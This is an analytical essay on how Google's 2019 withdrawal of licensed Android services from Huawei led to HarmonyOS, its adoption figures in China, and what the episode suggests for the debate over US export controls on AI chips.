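# Google's 2019 Android cutoff to Huawei as evidence on whether technology controls spur Chinese alternatives

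## What Google withdrew and what Huawei built

Huawei is a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and consumer electronics. In early 2019 it sold more smartphones than any company except Samsung, and those phones ran Android, Google's operating system. That May the United States government restricted exports to Huawei, and Google stopped supplying it with licensed Android software and Google's own apps for new phone models. Huawei then built an operating system called HarmonyOS, and by late 2026 phones running it outsold iPhones in China.

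People now cite the episode in debates over American controls on AI chips. Critics of the controls say that Washington pushed Huawei into creating a rival to Google's software, and that chip controls will likewise create rivals to Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips. How well the comparison holds depends partly on exactly what Google withdrew and where Huawei's customers noticed the loss.

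### The Entity List and the temporary licences

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US goods, software or technology without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), an organisation can be listed if there is a reasonable belief that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The reasons for listing Huawei, according to the department's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), included alleged financial services to Iran in breach of sanctions law, and obstruction of the investigation into them. American suppliers could still apply for licences, but officials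 would start from a presumption of denial.

On 19 May, days after the Trump administration blacklisted Huawei, Reuters cited an unnamed source as saying that Google had suspended all business with Huawei that involved transferring hardware, software or technical services, except those publicly available under open-source licences. RNZ's *Google suspends business with Huawei after Trump blacklist* (2019), which reproduces the Reuters story, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying only that the company was "complying with the order and reviewing the implications". Huawei did not blame Google. Abraham Liu, its representative to the EU institutions, said that Google had "zero motivation to block us", according to Android Authority's *HUAWEI has lost immediate access to Android and Google (Updated)* (2019).

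The next day the Commerce Department partly eased the restrictions by issuing a 90-day temporary general licence, which let American companies keep supporting equipment already in use. For phones, it allowed service, updates and patches only for models that the public could buy on or before 16 May 2019. The P30 Pro, a Huawei flagship from before the listing, therefore kept Google's apps and security patches. Android Central's *From the Editor's Desk* (2020) pointed out that the Mate 30 Pro, which came out a few months later, could not have them.

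The department then renewed the licence several times. *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019), by the law firm Wiley, describes an extension to 16 February 2020 that left the licence's scope unchanged. The final extension, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020), ran to 13 August 2020. Four days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) confirmed that the licence had expired, except for a narrow permission for security research on existing networks. In the same announcement, the department tightened the separate chip restrictions that cut off Huawei's supply from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

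It is not entirely clear how the expiry affected owners of the older phones. Google told the Washington Post that without the licence it could not provide security updates, or updates to its own apps, on existing Huawei devices (Android Police, 2020). Huawei told a customer that there would be "no impact" and promised to keep sending updates (Android Authority, 2020). Both may have been partly right, since Huawei could write and send system patches itself but could not supply Google's apps. The expiry affected only ageing phones, because new models had been cut off since May 2019.

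### The layers of a phone's software

"Android" can mean two different things, and the difference explains what Huawei lost. An Android phone's software is built on the Linux kernel, a program that divides the processor and memory among all the others and is free to everyone. Above the kernel is the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), the freely licensed core of Android, which anyone may use and modify without a contract with Google. AOSP is enough to make a working phone that can place calls, draw the screen and run apps.

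Google Mobile Services (GMS) is the layer that phone makers can get only under licence from Google. It consists of Google's proprietary apps, including the Play Store, Gmail and Maps, and programming interfaces that other companies' apps use for tasks such as showing maps or sending notifications. Most phone makers then add their own skin, the menus, icons and settings that make a Huawei phone look different from a Samsung. Huawei's skin is called EMUI.

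| Part of the software | Terms of supply | New Huawei models after 16 May 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AOSP | Free licence, open to anyone | Kept |
| GMS apps and programming interfaces | Commercial licence from Google | Lost |
| Google's technical support and early updates | Business relationship with Google | Lost |
| EMUI skin | Huawei's own work | Kept |

Huawei could still use AOSP after the cutoff. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, had told Reuters in March 2019 that nobody had the legal right to block a company from using the open-source licence, and he turned out to be right. Google's security fixes still reached Huawei through AOSP, although Fortune (2019) noted that they would arrive more slowly than when Google sent them directly to manufacturers.

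Some owners of the new phones tried to install the missing apps themselves. In February 2020 Tristan Ostrowski, the legal director for Android and the Play Store, warned them against it in a post that CnTechPost (2020) reproduced. He wrote that Google did not allow its services to run on devices it had not certified, so apps from unofficial sources would not work reliably, and that these apps might have been tampered with.

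Hardly any of this mattered in China, because the country bans most of Google's mobile apps and phone owners there already used domestic alternatives from companies such as Tencent and Baidu. RNZ's copy of the Reuters story forecast a minimal effect in China and a serious one in Europe, Huawei's second-biggest market, where it licensed GMS. Huawei shipped 59.1 million phones worldwide in the first quarter of 2019, about 50% more than a year earlier, according to the research firm IDC. *Google Suspending Huawei’s Android License Could Be a ‘Death Blow’* (Newcomb, 2019) quoted an analyst who said that most of the growth was outside China and that losing Google's store and services "would cripple it".

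In New Zealand, for example, Huawei's share of phone sales fell from a peak of nearly a quarter to about one in 20 by the first quarter of 2021, according to the technology journalist Bill Bennett, who drew on IDC's figures. Huawei was also short of chips by then, which explains some of the fall, but its phones were hard to sell without Google Maps, YouTube or Google Pay in a country where people used all three.

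Huawei replaced GMS with Huawei Mobile Services (HMS), which had an app store, AppGallery, in place of the Play Store. *HarmonyOS NEXT*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, describes HMS as replacing payment, search and mapping functions with Huawei's own. Huawei could reproduce functions like these by hiring engineers. But if another company's app used Google's interface for maps or payments, somebody had to rework that part for Huawei's interface before the app would run properly, and only Google could supply YouTube and Gmail.

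### HarmonyOS by version

Huawei Mobile Services (HMS) replaces the Google services that Huawei lost. HarmonyOS is an operating system, and its current version replaces the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), which Huawei never lost access to.

Huawei presented HarmonyOS in August 2019, three months after it was added to the Entity List, and used it first on televisions. Through 2020 its phones still shipped with what SoyaCincau described as "an open source version of Android, mated to Huawei Mobile Services", while the company promoted HarmonyOS as an all-new alternative. Outsiders could check that claim once Huawei gave developers a first beta of HarmonyOS for phones.

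Ron Amadeo of the technology site Ars Technica tried that beta and published his findings in February 2021. SoyaCincau reported that he could find no discernible change from Android 10, even in the EMUI skin on top. The Jamestown Foundation quotes him as calling HarmonyOS "essentially an Android fork", meaning a separately developed copy of the open-source program. Huawei did not put HarmonyOS on ordinary customers' phones until June 2021, but that release did not overturn his finding. The phone versions before version 5 contained AOSP code and ran Android apps, and are best thought of as Android-based HarmonyOS. This was mostly good news for customers in China, since their old apps kept working.

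Huawei's real break with Android came in October 2024 with HarmonyOS 5, first called HarmonyOS NEXT. TechNode's *Huawei’s native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates* (2026) noted that it dropped compatibility with Android apps. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, describes a system with its own kernel and programming language, developed without the Linux kernel or Android's open-source code. The Jamestown Foundation is inconsistent about Linux, calling the kernel distinct from it but also saying the source code relies "in large part" on Linux and other open-source kernels. The sources do not conflict about Android, however. HarmonyOS 5 and its successors, versions 6 and 7, are native HarmonyOS, which contains no Android code and runs only apps written for it.

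When Huawei gave up Android apps, it had to build a new supply of apps almost from nothing. In 2019 Geoff Blaber of the research firm CCS Insight told Newcomb that even with an alternative system, Huawei would still need the apps and services that developers built for Android. He cited Microsoft's failed phone system as a precedent. In September 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that getting an app ecosystem going had been harder than writing the system, and that Microsoft, Samsung and Nokia had all failed at it. His remarks are in 凤凰网's *余承东谈华为未来十年* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Ifeng.

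All of this happened in China. Elsewhere, Huawei's phones still mainly run EMUI, which is based on AOSP, according to Szutiak's *Huawei porzuci kultowy system?*, published on a Polish technology site in August 2026. Yu said in September that Huawei was considering taking HarmonyOS abroad gradually. Other Huawei leaders have talked of pilots in selected countries "very soon". TransMedia's *HarmonyOS Global* (2026), from Chile, found the leaders' statements contradictory enough to ask whether Huawei had given up on Western markets. So the customers hurt most by Google's withdrawal have mostly never been offered a phone with HarmonyOS.

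### How many people use it

On 24 November 2026, Huawei announced that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5, 6 or 7, about 25 months after the native system went on sale. Eight days earlier, an outside tracker, Qimiao Toolbox, had also estimated more than 100 million installations, according to TechNode. The tracker used data from Huawei's own app store, AppGallery, so its estimate is only a partial check on Huawei's figure.

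Huawei also counts more than 460,000 applications and services, compared with the roughly 15,000 native apps and "meta-services" that the Jamestown Foundation reported at the 2024 launch. According to DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices* (2026), Eric Xu said in August 2026 that HarmonyOS had more than 100,000 native applications and that its phones could access more than 400,000 apps. The November total of 460,000 seems to continue the larger count. If so, most of it consists of apps and services that Xu would not count as native.

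At the time of the October 2024 launch, reports said HarmonyOS was running on over a billion devices. That total included everything from smartphones to industrial systems. Native HarmonyOS, the Android-free version, had only just come out, so practically none of those devices can have been phones running it. The 100 million figure is therefore a better measure of whether Huawei has replaced Android.

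The market shares are estimates of phone sales by operating system from the research firm Counterpoint. In the third quarter of 2026, HarmonyOS had 22% of sales in China, compared with 18% for iOS and 60% for Android. Worldwide, HarmonyOS had 5%, iOS 21% and Android 74%. HarmonyOS's share in China was down slightly from a record 24% in the second quarter (Sharma, 2026, *Android just had one of its worst quarters, and Apple is benefiting*).

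A year earlier it had been 17%, according to 李 (2026), in *鸿蒙中国市场份额超苹果iOS，软件概念股走强*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Part of that rise came from other companies' falling sales. A worldwide memory shortage had pushed up phone prices, and the Chinese market shrank 10% while Huawei's sales there grew 12%. Had the market stayed level, the same growth would have raised Huawei's share from 17% to about 19%.

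HarmonyOS also passed Apple's iOS in China while it was still based on Android and could run Android apps. When the native version launched, the Jamestown Foundation already put HarmonyOS ahead of iOS with 17% of the market, based on sales of phones running the Android-based version. The order can change from quarter to quarter because new iPhones typically lift Apple's sales at the end of the year. In 2026, with the native version on sale, Counterpoint put HarmonyOS ahead by 19% to 17% in the first quarter, as TechNode reported, and by 22% to 18% in the third, which is impressive for software that cannot run Android apps.

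All these percentages are shares of phones sold in a quarter, and because people keep phones for years, the share of phones in use can be quite different. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) put shipments in China at 57.9 million phones for the third quarter. Applying Counterpoint's 22% to that gives about 13 million HarmonyOS phones, though the estimate is rough because the two firms count differently. The figure of 100 million devices on native HarmonyOS, which includes tablets and computers, indicates use better. It equals about one device for every 14 of China's 1.4 billion people.

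## How each side of the AI chip debate reads the case

### Controls on AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced computing chips to China. Chinese companies could no longer buy Nvidia's A100 and H100, two powerful chips for training and running AI models. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD then designed weaker versions that fell within the limits (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*, 2026).

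Nvidia's H20 was one of these weaker chips. Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. By then Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion.

Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The formal rule followed in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Since then, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

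In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By November the department had approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to congressional records (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

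Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. Beijing was an obstacle as well as Washington. It had restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them in.

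American policy is tightening again. On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect on remote access, where a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in another country. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting round the existing restrictions on shipping chips.

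Congress may go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that party leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

*China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the push gathered speed after allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), Huang resigned on 12 November and the board reinstated him eleven days later.

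### The backfire argument

The backfire argument is that denying a country a technology speeds up that country's development of a substitute enough to defeat the purpose of the denial. In the case of AI chips, Chinese companies would lose access to Nvidia's chips, which are better than any made in China. They would still want to build AI, so they would buy the best local chip, probably one from Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei would spend the revenue on research, while programmers who had to use Ascend would find its faults and write software for it. Eventually the chips would be good enough to export, and Nvidia would face a competitor around the world that it might never have had otherwise.

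Much depends on whether China exports its AI chips. If Huawei's Ascend chips sell only in China, the United States has lost a large market, but Nvidia still supplies everyone else. HarmonyOS has so far followed this pattern, selling well in China while Huawei has hardly offered it on phones elsewhere. It also matters how much controls speed up a Chinese substitute and how long they hold China back. If they bring a substitute forward by a year but leave China with worse chips for five, their supporters would call that a good trade.

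Only some of the best-known proponents of the argument that technology controls spur Chinese alternatives base it on phones. Google made an early version of it about Android itself, before HarmonyOS existed. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, cites HarmonyOS. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Huawei's Eric Xu make a similar argument based on other parts of Huawei's business.

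Within weeks of the Entity List decision, Google asked the Trump administration for an exemption, according to a June 2019 Financial Times report relayed by Wallbank (2019) in *Google Tells Trump Administration Its Proposed Huawei Ban Could Compromise Security*. Senior Google officials said that if they could not update Android on Huawei's phones, Huawei would develop its own version, which might be easier to hack. Google also stood to lose control of the software on those phones and the customer data that supports its advertising.

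Google correctly predicted that Huawei would make its own version of Android. But Google was warning about insecure phones, while people who now cite the episode are usually worried about a strong competitor. A badly secured copy of Android would have been a problem even if nobody had wanted to buy it.

ITIF's *Backfire*, published in October 2025, argues that American controls made Huawei more innovative while hurting its American suppliers. It attributes the launch of HarmonyOS to the restrictions and calls the system "a direct threat" to the global market shares of Android and Windows. This seems overstated, at least for phones, where HarmonyOS has only about 5% of worldwide sales. *Backfire* also credits HarmonyOS with "nearly a billion users", which is probably a count of devices of every kind.

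ITIF's other main evidence is its estimate that American companies missed out on at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Before the restrictions, about a third of Huawei's operating costs went to American suppliers. ITIF assumed that this share fell to 15%, and compared the result with several estimates of what Huawei would otherwise have bought. The 15% is a guess, because the American government does not publish the licences it granted. It is a cautious guess, since anecdotal evidence suggested a share of 5% to 10%, which would make the loss larger.

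Still, any export ban reduces exporters' sales. The $33 billion is a reasonable measure of what the policy cost, but it doesn't show whether the United States gained anything in return. On that question, ITIF relies on its account of Huawei's recovery, including evidence that the company had been preparing for restrictions since 2012.

ITIF does not think controls always fail. It says Washington could perhaps have broken Huawei around 2010, when Chinese technology was much weaker, but had lost that chance by the end of the decade. Someone could therefore accept ITIF's account of Huawei's phones and still support the 2022 controls on AI chips, if they thought China's AI chip industry was at an earlier and more vulnerable stage.

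In 2026 an interviewer asked Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun) how Huawei had come up with LogicFolding, a new chip design. According to Tom's Hardware, Xu replied that Huawei would not have done it without American pressure, and that he was grateful to the United States for enabling China's semiconductor industry "to truly grow".

Xu was talking about chips and did not mention HarmonyOS. He is knowledgeable, but Huawei would gain if Washington concluded that its controls were useless, and a sanctioned company would be expected to say that sanctions had made it stronger whether or not that was true.

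### Huang on developers

Huang gives the most detailed account of how a substitute improves, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang* in April 2026. Nvidia has a large stake in the question because its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware.

The argument starts from CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform for its chips. Huang said that developers want an "install base" above all, meaning many machines that can already run their software. Several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, so developers write for CUDA first. Their software makes Nvidia's chips more useful, which attracts more buyers, and the larger install base then attracts more developers.

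This could also work for Huawei. Huang said half of the world's AI developers are in China. If they cannot get Nvidia's chips, they will write software for Huawei's, and Huawei's install base will begin to grow in the same way.

Huang's account of how this would spread abroad depends on open models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release many of these models, which now run best on Nvidia's chips. Huang fears that Chinese developers will tune them for Huawei's chips instead. A company in India or the Middle East that wanted to use a Chinese model might then buy Huawei's hardware because the model worked best on it. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, released a model on Huawei's chips first.

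Patel doubted that the effect would be so strong, because American AI companies already run their models on several kinds of chip. Huang replied that moving a model from one kind to another takes a lot of work. They disagree about lock-in, which keeps users and developers on a platform because leaving would take time and money and mean losing software.

Huang cited the American telecommunications industry as a precedent, saying policies like the chip controls had left it "policied out of basically the world", but he did not explain which policies he meant. He also cited Huawei's growth, saying the company had just had the largest year in its history, and said a number of Chinese chip companies had gone public.

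Huang did not cite Android or HarmonyOS. Patel brought up smartphones to argue the other side. He said that Apple has sold excellent iPhones in China for years and Chinese companies built successful phones anyway, and that Tesla's electric cars had not locked in Chinese buyers either. Huang answered that people can easily switch car brands but that computing platforms are hard to replace, without saying which of the two a phone resembles.

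Huang has kept to this position. In December 2026 he said restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

### The case for controls

Supporters of the controls mostly do not judge them by sales. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that the AI race "is not simply about market share". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. On this view, ITIF's $33 billion is a cost that a government should expect to pay for security.

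They also argue that, whatever Washington did, China was going to replace American technology with products designed, and as far as possible made, at home, a process usually called indigenization. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, has pointed out that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors well before the 2022 controls. If so, selling chips to China would not have prevented a Chinese rival from emerging, and would have given Chinese companies better equipment in the meantime.

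Beijing's recent behaviour fits this. When Washington allowed the H20 back into China in 2025, the Chinese government pushed back, and Nvidia reportedly halted production that August, according to ITIF. When Washington allowed the H200, Beijing told companies to buy Chinese chips and had customs officers block the American ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of those companies apparently still wanted to buy from Nvidia.

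Beijing started turning Nvidia away after the controls began, so critics can say that the controls are the reason. A government that has seen its chip supply cut off, restored and cut off again has good reason to want its own. Better evidence would be what China was doing before the controls, and how fast it was moving.

Another argument concerns timing. Patel put it to Huang at length, although he said he was playing devil's advocate and did not know what he thought about selling chips to China. His example was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic held it back from the public so that other companies could fix their software first.

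Patel argued that American companies reach such capabilities first because they have more computing power, and that this gives everyone else time to prepare. He said China would probably get there eventually, but a delay could be very valuable in "these few critical years". He also argued that computing power would determine how many copies of a model China could run, and that a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

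Huang replied that China already has enough computing power for the things Patel was worried about. He said it can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has plenty of energy. Patel answered that his argument did not depend on any threshold, since any extra computing power helps to train a better model. This seems right, though it leaves open how much the extra computing power is worth compared with the market Nvidia gives up.

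If the controls are meant to delay China, a Chinese substitute that is worse than Nvidia's chips is a sign that they are working. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, defends the controls this way, arguing that Huawei remains well behind Nvidia and is not catching up. Even Tom's Hardware, which is sympathetic to Huang, accepts that the chip ban delayed Chinese AI development by a few years, though it presents the delay as a minor setback for China before the benefits arrived. Someone who thinks those years are decisive would call the delay a success.

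Patel also suggested that Huang was contradicting himself. Huang had said that Nvidia would win in China because its chips are better, and also that China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people who cannot get the better product will take the only one available.

That explains why Huawei's sales go up, but it does not show that Chinese developers end up with as much computing power as they would have had with Nvidia. The controls achieve very little if Huawei can make up the whole shortfall, but they hold Chinese developers back for as long as any of it remains. Huawei's revenue could be much the same in either case.

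Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the strictest policy of anyone quoted here. EconoTimes reports that he opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had less computing power, and Huang complained to Patel that the United States was giving up a market "all for the benefit of one company".

### Positions in between

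Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would rather control chipmaking equipment than chips. The backfire argument helps explain the appeal. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to turn to Huawei, and their programmers can stay with CUDA. Meanwhile, Huawei's manufacturers lack the machines they need to make a good substitute in large numbers.

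The drawback is that China gets more computing power immediately, which people who worry about the next few years most want to avoid. Equipment controls might also backfire by giving Chinese toolmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Xu gave thanks for the growth of the whole semiconductor supply chain, which presumably includes the toolmakers.

ITIF instead says that the United States should apply export controls "jointly with allies, or not at all", because otherwise foreign companies can take over the sales that American ones lose. It counts Japanese firms among those that gained from the restrictions on Huawei. This worry is sensible for components and machinery, which several countries make, but it is less relevant to Google's withdrawal, since no company in Japan or Europe could have supplied Huawei with the Play Store or YouTube.

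The policy in early December 2026 is a compromise, and the AI Overwatch Act would keep part of it. According to Faisal, the Act would block Blackwell-class chips, while the government currently allows the older H200 case by case. Huang has also said that the United States should get the best chips first and have the most of them, and that nobody is proposing to ship everything to China. Much of the practical argument is therefore about how old a chip should be before Nvidia may sell it there.

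## Did the cutoff cause HarmonyOS?

People who say the cutoff caused HarmonyOS can mean different things. Sacks (2026), in *Huawei Is Betting on the Future with HarmonyOS*, writes that the system "grew out of Huawei losing access to Google's Android", which suggests that it would not exist otherwise. Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, in *Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?*, say only that Huawei accelerated its work on the system. A third possibility is that Huawei would have written the software anyway but never have put it on its phones while Google's was available.

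Each claim needs different evidence. If the cutoff created HarmonyOS, Huawei should have had no such project under way in May 2019. If it sped up the project, Huawei should have put more people or money into it afterwards, or released it earlier than planned. If the cutoff gave HarmonyOS a market, similar companies that kept their Google licences should have stayed with Android.

### Huawei's work before 2019

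Huawei had been thinking about its own operating system for years before the 2019 cutoff. In 2012, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, pointed out the risk of relying on foreign systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation. In October of that year, the US House Intelligence Committee published a report criticising Huawei's business practices and its ties to the Chinese military. ITIF says Huawei began preparing for American restrictions then.

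In 2014 Huawei looked into using Microsoft's Windows Phone or Samsung's Tizen instead of Android. The next year it released LiteOS, a small operating system for connected devices such as appliances, and later used some of its functions in HarmonyOS. A May 2015 patent application covers another part of HarmonyOS, the one that lets several devices share tasks. In March 2019, two months before the Entity List decision, a Huawei spokesperson said the company had "backup systems but only for use in extenuating circumstances".

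The cutoff did not create the HarmonyOS project. Huawei presented the system three months after the decision, which is too little time to write an operating system from scratch, even one for televisions.

It is less clear how much Huawei had finished. LiteOS was not a phone system, the patent application covered only one part of HarmonyOS, and the spokesperson did not say what state the backup was in. Huawei presumably had no complete replacement ready in 2019, since HarmonyOS for phones was still essentially Android in early 2021.

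The early start doesn't rule out American policy as a cause, because Huawei was preparing for American restrictions. The threat of controls may have led to HarmonyOS even if the controls themselves did not. But large phone makers also have commercial reasons to want their own operating systems. Samsung developed Tizen without any threat of controls, presumably to depend less on Google.

### Five more years of Android code

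A critic of the controls could reply that a company turns its backup into a product only when it loses its first choice. Samsung had Tizen for years and kept selling Android phones. Huawei might have done the same, and the spokesperson's remark about "extenuating circumstances" suggests that it meant to keep its backup in reserve.

This argument would work best outside China, where Huawei lost its first choice, but Huawei has hardly sold any HarmonyOS phones there. In China, its first choice was AOSP with Chinese apps. Huawei never lost that option and kept using it until October 2024, more than five years after the cutoff.

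The five-year timeline fits two explanations. Building a phone operating system and persuading developers to write for it may simply take that long, in which case Huawei started in earnest in 2019 and used Android in the meantime to keep its customers. Or Huawei may have taken five years because it was not in much of a hurry.

After Google left, Huawei urgently needed substitutes for the Play Store and Google Maps abroad, but it did not have to replace Android itself. It chose to give up Android code, probably in part as insurance. Huawei had lost Google's services within days and its best chips a year later, so it had good reason to worry about what the US government might do next.

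Staffing records would be better evidence that the cutoff sped up the work. ITIF cites Chinese media reports that 10,000 engineers worked on HarmonyOS, but does not say when they joined. Huawei added more than 17,000 research employees between 2019 and 2024, but did not disclose which projects they worked on.

The spending figures are hard to interpret. Huawei's research budget more than tripled in real terms between 2013 and 2020, then grew more slowly. ITIF argues that the restrictions forced Huawei to devote more of its revenue to research, noting that the share averaged 20% from 2019 to 2023. But Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% in 2021, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), so research would have taken a larger share even if spending had stayed flat.

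The cutoff still probably sped up HarmonyOS, since a company that fears losing more suppliers would likely hurry. Nobody outside Huawei can tell by how many years.

### The loss of Google and the loss of chips

Losing Google's services in 2019 and losing advanced chips in 2020 hurt Huawei in different places and by very different amounts, though accounts of the case often treat them as one event.

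The loss of Google hurt Huawei in Europe almost at once. In the second quarter of 2019, about half of which came before the Entity List decision, Huawei's phone sales there fell 16% from a year earlier, while its shipments in China rose 38%, according to figures from the research firm Canalys reported in TechNode's *Huawei smartphone sales drop 16% in Europe* (2019). Analysts attributed the increase in China to patriotic buying. Counterpoint Research reported that Huawei's European market share fell from 24.9% to 19.3% in a single quarter.

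Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues made a more careful estimate, using phone sales in 26 European countries and the United States up to June 2020. They compared Huawei and its budget brand, Honor, with Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and other Chinese brands. Relative to those brands, sales of Huawei and Honor phones fell by 74.1% and their prices by 19.5%. The fall in prices suggests that fewer people wanted the phones, because a shortage would have pushed prices up.

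The 74.1% figure overstates the absolute damage, partly because other brands were growing, some of them at Huawei's expense. Huawei and Honor together sold 10.6 million phones in these countries in the second quarter of 2019 and 7.4 million a year later, a fall of about 30%.

Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues also modelled how buyers choose between phones and estimated that losing Google's services alone would cut Huawei's sales by 25.6% and Honor's by 35.5%. The rest of the gap may reflect damage to Huawei's reputation and doubts about whether it could still get 5G chips.

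There is no sign of similar damage in China. Huawei had 37% of phone sales there in 2019 and 38% in 2020, according to ITIF.

According to CSIS, the Entity List at first left large gaps in the restrictions on chips. American companies could still sell Huawei many chips that they made outside the United States, and Huawei could design its own chips and have foreign factories make them. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, to chips designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary. In August the department widened the rule to cover all chips made with American technology and sold to Huawei.

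Huawei had stockpiled chips while it still could, which delayed the damage and probably helped its 2020 sales. But by 2021 its share of the Chinese market had fallen to about 5%. Its worldwide share fell from 20% in 2019 to almost nothing, and had recovered only to 4% by December 2024. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. Early in 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year, which it considered optimistic.

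Part of the fall in Huawei's market share came from the sale of Honor, whose customers had counted toward Huawei's figures until November 2020. Huawei sold Honor that month for about $15 billion to a group of private and state-backed investors. The sale allowed Honor to buy foreign chips again and let Huawei save its own stockpile for network equipment and expensive phones.

ITIF therefore combines the two companies' shares, which averaged 29% of the Chinese market from 2022 to 2024. That is a much smaller drop from 38% than Huawei's own drop to 5%. But the combined figure understates Huawei's losses, because Huawei no longer owned Honor or earned anything from its phones. Honor was also able to recover because the restrictions no longer applied to it. Even allowing for the sale of Honor, the chip restrictions hurt Huawei far more in China than the loss of Google, which did no damage visible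 in the sales figures.

The chip controls complicate the idea that American controls gave HarmonyOS a market. They may have strengthened Huawei's wish to be independent, but they also reduced the number of phones that could carry its software. Huawei put HarmonyOS on customers' phones in June 2021, just as it was running out of phones to sell. Its phone business began to recover in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, which had a 5G chip designed by HiSilicon and made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. By April 2025 Huawei had about 18% of the Chinese phone market, level with Xiaomi. If Huawei had kept its chip supply, HarmonyOS would probably have reached far more people in its first two years.

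### State support and a protected market

Well before 2019, China's block on Google's services had given Huawei a very large market in which customers did not expect Google's apps. No European phone maker had such a market. Sacks notes that Chinese phone makers each run their own system of apps and services because of the block.

Chinese officials had also long wanted a domestic operating system. The Jamestown Foundation traces the ambition to a 1999 speech by the science minister, Xu Guanhua, who said the country's technology industry lacked a "core" and a "soul", meaning chips and an operating system. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. Still, officials' desire for a Chinese operating system had not been enough to produce a popular one by 2019, when most Chinese phones ran Android.

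State support and orders from state-owned companies also left Huawei better able to pay for an operating system while its phone business was collapsing, though hardly any of this money was for phone software. By 2019 Huawei had received about $75 billion in state support since its founding, by ITIF's count, mostly as credit and tax breaks. It has since received more than $30 billion to buy and build chip plants. China Mobile, which is state-owned, chose Huawei for 60% of its 5G station contracts in 2021.

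Help aimed at HarmonyOS itself seems to have come later. In 2024 Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, offered software companies incentives to write native HarmonyOS apps. The city aimed to produce more than a tenth of the country's native HarmonyOS apps by the end of the year. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong had similar schemes, and local governments released HarmonyOS versions of their own apps for services such as healthcare and transport. This probably helped HarmonyOS more than a general subsidy would have, because the system's main weakness was a shortage of apps.

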